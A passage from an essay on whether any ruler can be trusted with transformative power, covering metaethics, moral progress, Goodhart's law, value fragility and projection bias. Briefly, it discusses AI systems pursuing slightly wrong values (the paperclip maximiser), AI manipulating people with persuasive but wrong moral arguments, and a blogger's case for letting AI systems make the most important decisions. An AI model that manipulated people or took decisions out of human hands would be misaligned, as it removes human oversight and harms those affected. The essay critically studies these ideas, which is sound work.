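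The last candidate is the neglect of digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers), which lies mostly in the future. Bentham's Bulldog expects that if such minds are possible, people could create so many that they would eventually far outnumber everyone else. Humans might then neglect them on an enormous scale, which the blogger treats as a reason to let AI systems make the most important decisions. But there is no agreed test for whether a computer system feels anything. Giving rights to systems that feel nothing would take resources and political influence away from beings that do feel, so caution doesn't clearly favour either granting or withholding rights.

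In all these cases, the people who would suffer from the error have little or no say in the decision. The same is true of the children in the official's mills, which is one reason her mistake could last.

### Can anyone be wrong if there are no moral facts?

Williams writes for moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. For a realist, moral error is a false moral belief. Everyone could share that belief, and it might survive any amount of reflection. A ruler would therefore find it very hard to show that she is fit to rule, since neither her conscience nor her people's approval would prove her right. Anyone who wants to check her faces the same difficulty, because judges and voters have no better access to the moral facts. Realism therefore supports keeping decisions open to correction more clearly than it supports giving any particular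 person or group the final say.

Many people are not consistent moral realists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*, experiments suggest that many people think at most one side of a moral disagreement can be right, but that a significant number do not. People are more likely to take this view of disagreements about robbery than about abortion. For someone who rejects realism, the argument for distrust needs another account of what it means for a ruler to be wrong.

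Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false relative to something like a society's moral code. In its crudest form, this view implies that whatever a society accepts is right for it, so a society could never be wrong. A more careful relativist can say that what is right depends on what the code's fundamental standards imply, which the society may not have noticed. Americans before the Civil War could then have been wrong about slavery by their own values, as some of their own critics told them. The official could be wrong in the same way if her order violates her society's deeper principles.

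This version still has trouble with dissidents who reject the fundamental standards themselves, and more trouble with powerful people who shape those standards. One suggestion is that a society's standards have authority because its members agreed to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that a few powerful members may have dictated the terms. It might have been prudent for the less powerful to accept, but it is not obvious that this would give the standards any genuine authority. A ruler with transformative power could go further, because she could run the schools and the press until most people came to share her values. A relativist who judged her by the new code would have to say that she had become right. To keep the argument for distrust, relativists need some limit on which codes count. David Wong, a philosopher who defends a moderate relativism, thinks that there can be more than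 one true morality, but that human needs and the requirements of cooperation rule many codes out.

Constructivists locate the standard for a judgement in the person who makes it. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif, 2025) examines Sharon Street's version in detail. In her version, someone has a reason to do something if the judgement that she has that reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other values. She can still make two kinds of mistake. She can get the facts wrong, like a creature that wants to survive but eats a plant it doesn't know is poisonous, or she can hold a value that conflicts with her other values.

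Greif doubts that the theory can identify mistakes of the second kind. His example is Joe, who values both his long-term health and smoking. Joe should give up smoking if he starts from his health, but sacrifice his health if he starts from smoking. Street says he should start from the value he holds more strongly. Greif replies that someone who starts from the weaker value is still valuing, even if he does it badly. Street's rule is therefore an extra assumption about how people ought to reason, which is the kind of assumption her theory was meant to avoid. The official might have the same problem if she believed both that children should not suffer for their parents' station and that labourers' children deserve less schooling.

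A ruler whose values were perfectly consistent would raise a worse problem. Philosophers often imagine an ideally coherent Caligula, who enjoys torturing people and has no other values that conflict with it. On Street's view, he makes no mistake. His subjects would still have strong reason to keep him from power, but they would have to object that his values were dangerous to them rather than mistaken. Kantian constructivists try to avoid this result by arguing that valuing anything commits a person to some moral conclusions.

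### How an expressivist can admit to being wrong

The problem is hardest for expressivists, who think that moral judgements express attitudes such as approval and disapproval, or plans about how to act, rather than describe the world. An expressivist can easily call someone else's moral view mistaken, because doing so expresses disagreement with it. It is much harder to see what she could mean by saying that her own view might be mistaken, since she doesn't disagree with herself.

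Simon Blackburn, the best-known defender of expressivism, answers that the official can worry about how she came to hold the view. He admires information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence, and he sees that other people form bad opinions when they lack these qualities. To exempt himself would be "unpardonably smug". So when he says that he might be wrong, he means roughly that he might change his mind if he improved in these respects. The official can doubt her order in this sense if she can imagine that a year of teaching labourers' children would change her mind.

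In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), Andy Egan argued that Blackburn's account explains most moral doubt but not the deepest kind. Suppose I have a stable moral belief, one that no change I regarded as an improvement would lead me to give up. On Blackburn's account, I can't make sense of the idea that this belief is mistaken. But I can easily think someone else's stable belief is mistaken, because I needn't accept their starting point. Blackburn's account would then be smug after all, because it would make me immune to a kind of error that other people can make.

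Blackburn replied that Egan had confused changes that are improvements with changes the believer would regard as improvements. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, thinks the reply is correct but incomplete, because Blackburn never says exactly what state of mind someone is in when she thinks she might be fundamentally wrong. Ridge tries to fill the gap with a theory of the word "might". Gamester (2021), in *Fallibility without Facts*, keeps Blackburn's idea but argues that when two reasonable outlooks disagree fundamentally, it may be indeterminate which is correct, in which case I have no special immunity to error.

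Ridge also points out that I might judge a series of changes to be improvements by my present standards, by the standards I would have at the end, or by those I would have at each stage. If a ruler surrounded by flatterers judged each change by the standards she had at that stage, she could think every one an improvement and still end up with views that would have horrified her at the start. She could avoid this only by holding on to some of her earlier standards or listening to people who still had them.

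Whichever side of this debate is right, expressivism does little to weaken the argument for distrust. The people deciding whether to trust the ruler can call her mistaken without any of these difficulties, because they are not the ruler. If Egan is right, the problem arises only when the ruler tries to doubt her own most settled convictions, and under premise 3 we already expected her to fail at that.

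### Would moral progress survive?

Most of the past wrongs Williams lists are practices that many societies have abandoned. Someone who trusts humanity can therefore accept that people make terrible moral errors but argue that they tend to correct them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, belief in progress came to seem naive after the world wars, colonial conquest and environmental destruction, but moral and political philosophers have revived the idea in the last decade.

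Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give the most detailed account of how such correction happens. They focus on inclusiveness, meaning how many beings' interests people count. In *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress* (2016), they argued that human psychology is flexible enough for hostility to outsiders to change with conditions. People develop a more exclusive morality when they grow up with signs that other groups threaten them, and more inclusive moralities can spread in safer conditions.

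The same theory explains why progress is fragile. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good", meaning that it is likely to be widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions. Physical insecurity, disease, fierce competition between groups and a lack of institutions for peaceful cooperation all work against it. Allan Gibbard, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, finds the term strange but thinks the point is probably right. He also notes that Buchanan and Powell see no uniform tendency towards progress.

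Moral progress is good evidence against premise 3 when the holder of power is humanity as a whole, because the reformers and the institutions that responded to them were part of humanity. It is much weaker evidence when the holder is a single ruler. Other people had to argue with slave-owners, organise against them and finally defeat them, because most owners did not reason their way out of owning slaves. The question is whether such correction could continue if one person or a small group controlled what everyone else could say and do.

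In their review of Buchanan and Powell's *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Brownstein and Kelly (2019) stress that believing conditions are threatening is enough to make people more hostile to outsiders. A ruler who controls the news can create that belief, and she has a motive to do so if frightened people are easier to govern. She could then undo moral progress without making anyone poorer or less safe.

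Williams thinks that to end a moral catastrophe, a society has to recognise what it is doing wrong and be able to stop. He recommends open debate for the first and flexible institutions for the second. A powerful ruler could act faster than a parliament, for example by closing every factory farm by decree. But *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe? (2019)*, a critique of Williams, points to the many moral revolutionaries who seized power and led their societies into disaster. On this view, a constitution that is hard to amend delays good changes but also protects people from bad ones.

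The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a policy can be easy to reverse without being easy to impose. Williams recommends sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless people who have lived with it choose to renew it. These make mistakes easier to undo but don't help anyone seize power. An unchecked ruler, by contrast, can impose a policy at once, and nobody else can reverse it.

Williams's best example of the danger is the Corwin Amendment, which the United States Congress passed in 1861. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and prevented any later amendment from restoring that power. Its supporters hoped to avoid a civil war. Too few states ratified it, and the country abolished slavery by constitutional amendment in 1865.

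## Why small flaws may matter more when power is large

The argument for distrust assumes that power magnifies the effects of a ruler's failings. In the simplest version, the damage grows in proportion to the number of people she rules. Several writers on AI safety go further and suggest that, with enough power behind them, even slightly wrong values could produce a future with almost nothing good in it. If that is true, a ruler who is nearly right about everything may be hardly safer than one who is badly wrong.

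### The fragility of value

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known statement of this view in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claimed that any future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". Human values have many parts, and he thinks losing just one can sometimes ruin the whole. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it for ever. A mind that wanted to feel love and discovery, but didn't care whether those feelings were about anything real, would feel that it had found the perfect lover without having met anyone. A mind that didn't care about conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

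Yudkowsky was writing about machines. His standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything it can reach into them. But his reasoning doesn't depend on whether the powerful agent is a machine or a human.

The examples are weaker than they look, because each removes an entire value, which is a large change. Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) cites a similar objection from the AI researcher Katja Grace. Grace argues that one could equally call human faces fragile, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but computer systems that learn to draw faces almost never leave out the nose. Yudkowsky's defenders need a more general argument to show that small errors are ruinous. They usually appeal to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once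 they start aiming at the measure.

### Testing the argument with numbers

Suppose a ruler rates many plans in order to choose one. Her ratings and the plans' true values both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), are measured in standard deviations from the average plan, and have a correlation of 0.9. A plan that she rates at *u* then has an expected true value of 0.9*u*, so the plan she rates highest is worth, on average, 90% as much as the best plan available, however many she examines.

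| Plans examined | True value of the best plan | True value of the plan she picks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.38 |

Her loss grows from about 0.15 to about 0.49 standard deviations as she gets more options, but she also achieves more. Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls this mild shortfall "regressional" and points out that someone who faces no other problem should still choose the option with the highest rating.

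The result depends on the bell curve, under which very large errors are extremely rare. Suppose each rating is the true value plus an independent error. A rating of 6 could then be 3 of value and 3 of error, or 0 of value and 6 of error. If value and error follow the same bell curve, the even split is about 8,000 times likelier. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives an example of a heavy-tailed curve, in which extreme results are less rare. Under that curve, the rating is nearly three times likelier to be all error than evenly split. If errors have heavy enough tails compared with true values, the plans at the very top of her list are there almost entirely because of error, and their expected value falls back to that of an average plan. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise proves that Goodhart's law depends critically on the tail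 of the gap between the measure and the goal. When that tail is long, pursuing the measure can even damage the goal.

If a ruler's plan turns out no better than average, how bad that is depends on which plans are being averaged. One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected that a result no better than making no effort only leaves us where we started. That is fair if making no effort means leaving the world alone. It is less reassuring if the average covers all the ways a ruler could rearrange the whole world, since most of them would kill everyone.

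Garrabrant also describes a case, which he calls "extremal", where the correlation itself breaks down. Suppose the correlation is still 0.9, but limited resources rule out any plan whose rating squared plus true value squared is more than 25. A plan rated at 3 is still worth about 2.7, but no possible plan rated at 4.5 is worth more than 2.2, and the only possible plan rated at 5 is worth nothing. Searching harder for highly rated plans therefore helps the ruler only up to a point, after which it leads to worse plans.

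The official could run into this problem if she ranked plans by family earnings. Among ordinary districts, the richer ones probably have better schools, so her ranking would serve the children fairly well as long as nobody tried to maximise earnings at the expense of everything else. But the plan with the highest possible earnings might put every child in the mills.

A small flaw can therefore lead to disaster only if the flawed values also diverge from the correct ones at the extremes. We can't infer whether they will from a correlation observed in ordinary life.

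### Carlsmith's deeper atheism

Carlsmith's essay applies the fragility argument to people. He first notes that the argument, as usually stated, includes no threshold of similarity between two sets of values beyond which it stops applying. If it counts against AI systems with slightly wrong values, it may also count against many humans.

Some people want things that Yudkowsky would regard as ruinous. Some of Carlsmith's friends are content with the idea of repeating the best experiences for ever, or of living in a machine that supplies them. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, have a lot in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's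 comparison of moral systems to train lines that share a track through the middle of the San Francisco Bay Area and then end in different cities. It hardly matters which train people take until they travel beyond the shared track.

The next step in the argument is that these people might not agree even if they thought for longer. Yudkowsky expects an AI system's values to drift when it reflects on them, because experience corrects false beliefs but not consistent goals. Someone who is wrong about the strength of a bridge will find out, but no similar evidence will correct someone who consistently values paperclips. Carlsmith replies that people also have conflicting motives, and may resolve them differently depending on where they start. A moral realist could resist this step if she thought reflection led people to the moral facts. Many human motives are also selfish, so Bob wants good things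 for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally.

If every small difference in values is ruinous, then each person should regard everyone else as a kind of paperclip maximiser. She can't trust the person she will be next year either, because her values may shift a little when she reads a book, falls in love or has indigestion. The "deeper atheist" of the title therefore trusts nobody as dictator except her present self. Yudkowsky, by contrast, has little faith in AI systems but some in human hearts.

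Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion, and he says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. He treats it as a warning that something needs to change in the assumptions, which include that almost any capable agent will seek power, that somebody will pursue some goal with extreme intensity, that value is fragile, and that reflection has no fixed destination. He thinks all of them are open to question, and that a great many humans would do far better with the future than fill it with paperclips. If he is right about humans, that is also some evidence about machines. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* also doubts that what AI systems most want would be basically worthless to humans, because their training begins with a vast amount of human content.

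A commenter on the essay raised another difficulty. If it were always bad for me when the world gained powerful beings with different values, ordinary population growth would be bad for me too, since each new person reduces my share of power. Yet hardly anyone would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion.

The conclusion is also useless as advice about whom to trust. Everyone who accepted it would nominate themselves, and an ambitious ruler could use it to justify seizing power. Carlsmith draws the more modest lesson that much of the danger comes from the dictatorship rather than from the flaw in the dictator's values. People have never shared exactly the same values, and they live together partly because courts, rivals and other checks keep any one of them from becoming dictator. He adds that a balance of power is not enough by itself, because people would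 fare badly if all the strong parties were indifferent to human welfare, however evenly those parties shared power.

### When power arrives faster than wisdom

As mentioned earlier, Wei Dai suspects that humans, who formed their values in familiar conditions, behave sensibly only in a small range of situations and badly in many of the situations around it. AI systems could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up. Their values might then no longer apply, or might give "essentially random answers". This could happen even if nobody pursued a goal to the extreme and everyone agreed.

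One of his examples is a computer game in which creatures that seem conscious have evolved by accident. Is it acceptable to switch the game off? What if the player saves it first but never intends to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in another copy? Most people have no settled intuition about such cases. Keeping the game running isn't a safe default, because it could use resources that would do more good elsewhere. A ruler might have to settle questions like these for billions of beings within a few years.

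Dai also expects AI to create new ways to lead people astray. Even helpful AI systems might produce moral arguments that are persuasive but wrong, or offer pleasures that some part of a person cannot resist. Other systems might manipulate people on purpose, and he thinks attackers would have an advantage because it is much easier to check whether someone has adopted a new belief than to tell manipulation from a good argument.

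Other AI safety researchers replied that people can notice when they are out of their depth and reason carefully, and that human reasoning has worked well in conditions very unlike those it evolved in. Dai agreed that careful reasoning may eventually reach the right answers, at least for some people, but pointed out that it often goes wrong in the meantime. Another critic thought the danger came from reflection, because a grand theory could persuade a ruler that she should kill a whole class of people, against her instincts. Dai came to see instinct and reasoning as checks on each other, though both can be wrong in the same direction.

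It is also hard to see how values could fail if they are the standard by which we judge outcomes. Dai replies that a random response to a strange situation doesn't deserve to count as someone's real values. That seems right, but then perhaps nobody, including the ruler, knows what her real values imply for the decisions that matter most. The correlation of 0.9 isn't reassuring here, because it describes how well her ratings work in conditions she has left behind.

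### How narrow is the target?

The philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill reach a related conclusion without supposing that anything goes obviously wrong. In their *Better Futures* essays, they ask how much of the best achievable future people would get if they survived, grew rich and mostly got what they wanted. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), they call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. They argue that very few likely futures would qualify unless people deliberately aimed for them.

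Their clearest example comes from population ethics, which studies how to compare populations of different sizes. On the total view, a population's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On critical-level views, a life adds value only if its wellbeing is above some positive level, and a life below that level makes the world worse. Suppose the same resources could support one billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each, or 100 billion people with a wellbeing of 5 each. On the total view, the larger population is worth 500 billion and the smaller 100 billion. With a critical level of 6, the smaller population is worth 94 billion and the larger is worth minus 100 billion, which is worse than having no people. A ruler who chose the wrong theory could lose most of the achievable value even though everyone alive was glad to exist.

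Moorhouse and MacAskill list many other choices of this kind, including how to treat digital minds, what makes a life go well and who should own distant galaxies. They suggest that the effects of these choices on the future's value may multiply rather than add. In their simple model, each factor takes a random value between 0 and 1, and the future's value is the product of the factors. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and even one at the 99.9th percentile is worth only 0.48. A future that scored 0.9 on all five would be worth 0.59, but if one of those scores fell to 0.1, its value would drop to about 0.07. If a single error can remove most of the future's value, Williams's argument that a society probably makes at least one grave moral error becomes much more worrying.

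The model is only an illustration, and *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticises it for leaving out futures that are worse than nothing. The omission matters for judging rulers, because people who fear a tyrant usually fear what she would do to them more than the benefits she might fail to provide.

The phrase "a small fraction of the best" can also mislead. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value could still be wildly better than the world today. Moorhouse and MacAskill define value by the gambles people should accept. So if a safe and happy future has less than half the value of the best one, we should prefer a 50/50 gamble between the best future and extinction to a guarantee of the happy one. They admit this is unintuitive. Anyone who would refuse the gamble has a reason to doubt that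 the target is so narrow, and could reasonably trust a ruler who would reliably deliver the happy future.

They answer that it is surprisingly hard to construct a moral view on which a wide range of futures count as nearly the best. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a perfect society confined to the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. A view that puts a low ceiling on value avoids this, but if it counts good and bad things separately, a small proportion of suffering across many galaxies can cancel out most of the good.

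### Would reflection bring people together?

A narrow target would be less of a problem if people's values converged as they thought harder. A surprising number of the series' readers have said that even a global dictator would probably work out what was best, come to want it and mostly bring it about. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, argues against this. People agree today about the importance of health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, they will have to decide what to use them for. People have also done little moral reflection so far, so their agreement now doesn't show that they would still agree after much more of it. Two walkers who set out from the same place will be close together after ten metres, whatever directions they choose, but may be far apart after a hundred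 miles.

The essay also makes an argument that applies whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, the truth may seem so alien that people would refuse to act on it even after learning it. If there aren't, nothing obvious would lead people with different starting points to the same detailed answers. However, many moral disagreements are about empirical facts, such as what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia, and better information could settle those. Carlsmith calls strong convergence a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended, which seems fair. It might be true, but it is not a safe reason for giving one person unlimited power.

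### Bargaining and restraint

People who never agree about values can still make deals. If most of humanity wanted a pleasant, free society in the Milky Way and a minority of utilitarians wanted to use as many galaxies as possible, the majority could keep the Milky Way and let the minority have the rest. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. Forethought thinks such deals are the most likely route to a mostly great future if only a narrow range of futures would qualify, and that they could work even if only a small minority held the correct view. Partly because of arguments like these, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from less than 1% of what it could be to between 5% and 10%.

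Bargaining has limits. Two groups that both want every galaxy for different purposes have much less to gain from a deal, and some groups might threaten to create things that others hate. More importantly for the question of trust, bargaining requires several parties with power of their own, and a single unchecked ruler doesn't have to bargain with anyone. If only a few people hold power, it is also less likely that at least one of them holds the correct view.

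A ruler could also stop short of the extremes. Garrabrant recommends choosing an option with a high rating, but not one so high that it leads into unfamiliar territory. In the example with limited resources, a ruler who settled for a plan rated at 3 would get 2.7, while one who insisted on a 5 would get nothing. A 2025 result by Cassidy Laidlaw, mentioned in the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, supports the same strategy. If a measure correlates well enough with the goal under some familiar way of acting, and the new way of acting stays close enough to it, there is a limit to how far the measure can mislead.

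Most human rulers have probably been restrained in this sense, if only because they wanted many things and could not get all of them. Transformative power would remove some of those practical limits. To the ruler, settling for a 3 when a 5 is available looks like throwing away two-fifths of the value. She will settle for the 3 only if she doubts her own ratings or if somebody else can force her to.

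## Misjudging what other people value

A ruler who doubts her own ratings could rate plans by what the people affected want, if she knows what they want. The official with the mills thought she knew because she assumed most families would want what she had wanted at their age.

Projection means estimating other people's values or preferences from one's own. Psychologists mostly study it through the false consensus effect, in which people who make a choice give higher estimates of how common that choice is than people who choose differently. The effect is a difference between two groups' estimates, so it can occur even when nobody overestimates how many people agree with them.

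Pluralistic ignorance is believing that others do not share one's view when they do. A population can show both this and false consensus, although the two sound like opposites. Suppose that 70% of the city's families want their children to stay at school. These families guess that 45% want this, while the remaining families guess 30%. The 15-point gap is a false consensus effect, because supporters of schooling think their view is more common than opponents do. But the supporters also show pluralistic ignorance, because they think they are a minority. If the official asked either group what most people want, she would get the wrong answer.

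### The sandwich boards

*The “False Consensus Effect”* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) named the effect and reported four studies of it at Stanford. In one, 320 students each read one of four short stories that ended in a choice, estimated how many of their peers would choose each option, and then said what they would do themselves. In one story, a shopper praises a supermarket and then learns that a crew has filmed her for a television commercial. Students who would let the supermarket use the film thought 76% of their peers would too, while those who would refuse thought 57% would. The gap averaged 17 points across the four stories.

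Another study used a questionnaire on 34 traits, habits and expectations. The difference went in the predicted direction for 32 of them, though many were small enough to be due to chance. It was largest for expectations about public events, such as whether anyone would use nuclear weapons in the next ten years, and smallest for everyday activities such as playing tennis. Perhaps students relied less on their own habits as a guide when they could see what their friends did.

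The best-known study gave 80 students a real choice. When they arrived for an experiment on communication, the researcher asked them to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". They could refuse without losing their course credit. Forty-eight (60%) agreed. On average, those who agreed estimated that 62% of students would do so, which was almost exactly right, while those who refused estimated 33%, which was far too low. Among students offered the "Eat at Joe's" board, 70% agreed, but those who agreed guessed only 61%. The false consensus effect still appeared in this group, because those who refused guessed even lower, at 43%.

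Ross and colleagues also had the students judge the personalities of two supposed earlier participants, one who had agreed and one who had refused. Students who had refused drew much stronger conclusions about the character of the person who agreed. A ruler with the same habit would treat objections to her plans as evidence about the objectors' personalities, when they may be evidence about what her people want.

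### Dawes's objection

The psychologist Robyn Dawes objected in 1989 to calling the false consensus effect "false". Someone who knows nothing about other people's choices still has one piece of evidence, her own choice, and would be wrong to ignore it.

Suppose *p* is the share of people who would wear the board, and she starts out thinking every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely. She then finds that she would wear it herself. This is twice as likely if 80% of people would wear it as if 40% would, so she should now weight each possible share in proportion to its size. Her probability density for *p* becomes 2*p*, and her best estimate is its mean, ∫2*p*² d*p* from 0 to 1, which is two thirds. A refuser who reasons the same way concludes that one third would wear it, so their estimates differ by 33 points although neither has made a mistake.

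Ross and colleagues found gaps of 17 points in the stories and 29 with the real boards, both smaller than that. Dawes (1999) later explained why, in general, one person's behaviour is evidence about the population, even when that person is oneself. What is common in a population is correlated with what each member does, and correlation runs both ways.

The calculation assumes that the person has no other information. If she has observed *n* people, including herself, and *k* of them would wear the board, her best estimate is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). So if she knows the choices of *m* other people, her own choice should change her estimate by only 1/(*m* + 3). This is about 33 percentage points when she knows nobody else's choice and about 4 percentage points when she knows the choices of twenty others.

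In *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, Krueger and Clement (1994) tested whether people reduce their projection in this way. They described the sandwich-board experiment to 222 students and asked how many participants had agreed. They then told the students to imagine meeting one, then three, then twenty participants by chance, all of whom had agreed. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the estimates of students who would have worn the board and those who would not.

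| Others known to have agreed | Gap under Dawes's calculation | Gap in the students' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 20 |
| 3 | 17 | 17 |
| 20 | 4 | 15 |

The students projected less than Dawes's calculation allows when they had no information about others, but more than three times as much as it allows when they had information about twenty cases. After hearing that twenty out of twenty had agreed, the students who would have refused guessed that only 52% of participants had agreed, whereas the calculation gives 91%.

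A student who doubted that twenty imaginary acquaintances were a fair sample could reasonably have stayed close to her first guess. The results of another of their experiments are harder to excuse. In it, 97 students said whether they agreed with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly". Each then saw the answer of one other student, apparently drawn at random from a database. That answer was as good evidence as their own, but it moved their final estimates by less than 10 points, while their own moved them by 21.

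The students expected the stranger to project about as much as they did themselves, yet they barely changed their own estimates. In a further experiment, Krueger and Clement warned some students about the bias, showed others the correct figure after each of 40 estimates, and did both for a third group. The correct figures made estimates a little more accurate overall, but none of these measures reduced the projection. Dawes is right that people with no other information should project, but Krueger and Clement's evidence indicates that people keep projecting when they have better information, even after being warned about the bias.

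### Predicting a patient's wishes

Medicine provides a test of whether people project less onto someone they have known for decades, because doctors often need to know what an unconscious patient would have wanted. In most American states they turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who is supposed to make the decision the patient would have made. Researchers measure surrogates' accuracy by asking patients who can still answer what they would want in hypothetical illnesses, and separately asking their surrogates to predict the answers.

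The standard review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), combined 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. According to the summary in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007), surrogates correctly predicted what the patient wanted about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin appointed by default, and those who had discussed the patient's wishes did no better than those who had not. Several studies found that physicians did worse than surrogates.

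Later figures are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median agreement of 71%, with the middle half of results between 64% and 75%. A 1994 study it covers found that surrogates were more accurate if they had talked with the patient beforehand. But *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, interprets the wider evidence as showing that neither formal nor informal planning easily improves accuracy.

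Even these percentages overstate how well surrogates know patients' wishes, because on some questions nearly everyone gives the same answer. Another study, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs about treatment after a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, the surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so surrogates who knew nothing about the patients could have done just as well by always answering yes. Of the five patients who would have refused it, the surrogates identified one. The researchers also calculated kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Across the four scenarios, it ranged from −0.02 to 0.18.

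Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a simple rule that ignores everything about the individual except their prognosis. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and don't want it otherwise. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. In these scenarios, knowing what people generally want predicted patients' choices about as well as knowing the patient did. This is encouraging for rulers, who can't know a million people personally but can survey them. However, the rule is wrong about people with unusual wishes, such as someone who would want doctors to keep her alive in a permanent coma.

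It is less certain how far surrogates' errors follow their own wishes. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships whether they would accept a burdensome treatment as its chance of success fell from 90% to 10%. The participants answered for themselves, predicted their partner's answer and decided on their partner's behalf, in random order. On average, their predictions did not differ from their own choices. This fits the idea that people project their own wishes onto their partners, but it doesn't prove that the predictions were wrong, because Batteux and colleagues did not question the partners, and couples may want similar things. A match between averages also doesn't show that each person's prediction followed their own wishes.

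Participants deciding for their partner accepted treatment at a chance of success about five points lower than they thought their partner would require. Surrogates may therefore make some of their mistakes despite knowing what the patient wants. A wife can know that her husband would refuse treatment and still be unable to let him die. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* likewise concludes that surrogates can't entirely put their own wishes aside, but that some of their inaccuracy may come from different attitudes to risk. Doctors may also lean towards what they would want for themselves. *End-of-Life Care Decision-Making in Stroke* describes an experiment in which clinicians who had heard about a patient's values from the family made the same recommendations as clinicians who had not.

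### Welfare claimants and everyone else

Relatives at least know the person they are deciding for, but officials often decide for a group they don't belong to. In *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) asked people whether a public servant or an AI program should decide applications for welfare benefits. The program was faster but wrongly rejected more people. In the American version, with 987 participants, public servants took eight weeks. The program saved one to six weeks, but its rate of false rejections was 5 to 30 percentage points higher. Participants rated each combination of time saved and added errors from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program).

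People currently claiming benefits were on average 5.9 points less willing to accept the program than non-claimants. Dong and colleagues then had some participants answer as they thought the other group would. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' acceptance by 6.4 points, so they predicted roughly the answers they would have given themselves. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' acceptance by 4.8 points, so they too made little allowance for the difference between the groups. However, the sample included relatively few claimants, and their true error could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 9.2 points.

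A second study paid 1,462 people in the United Kingdom, about half of them claimants, a few pence for each accurate prediction. The difference between the groups was almost the same, at 5.7 points, but this time non-claimants made clearly larger errors. They overestimated claimants' acceptance by 4.2 points, while claimants were off by 0.9 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Non-claimants who had received other benefits in the past, knew current claimants or expected to claim soon did not predict noticeably better.

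Dong and colleagues suggest that people in a weak position have more reason to learn how the dominant group thinks than the dominant group has to learn how they think. Their data fit this idea but do not test it. The errors were only a few points on a 100-point scale, but they matter because non-claimants have most of the votes and run most of the offices. About a fifth of the American participants were claimants, so a government that set the program's speed and accuracy by average opinion would mostly follow people who never have to live with a false rejection. If it asked those people to imagine themselves as claimants, it would still make the program too hasty.

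### Thinking others more selfish than they are

Surveys often find that decent people expect selfishness from others, although projection should make them expect decency. For *Perceptions Matter* (2016), the Common Cause Foundation, a British organisation that studies social values, surveyed 1,000 adults in the United Kingdom. It found that 74% gave more importance to compassionate values, such as helpfulness and honesty, than to selfish ones, such as wealth and status. But 77% thought their fellow citizens were more selfish and less compassionate than those citizens reported being.

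Andre, Boneva, Chopra and colleagues found a similar gap in *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (2024), which surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. They asked whether people would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. 69% said they would, but on average people guessed that only 43% of others in their country would, which is an example of pluralistic ignorance. The survey also showed a false consensus effect, since people who were willing to give tended to expect more willingness from others.

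Misjudgements like this can be self-fulfilling, because many people will contribute to a common effort only if they think others will. A ruler who shares the public's low opinion of itself might also force people to do what they would have done willingly, or not attempt policies that most of them would support. The official's order partly reflects a similarly low opinion of people, since she expects families to prefer a child's wages to the child's education.

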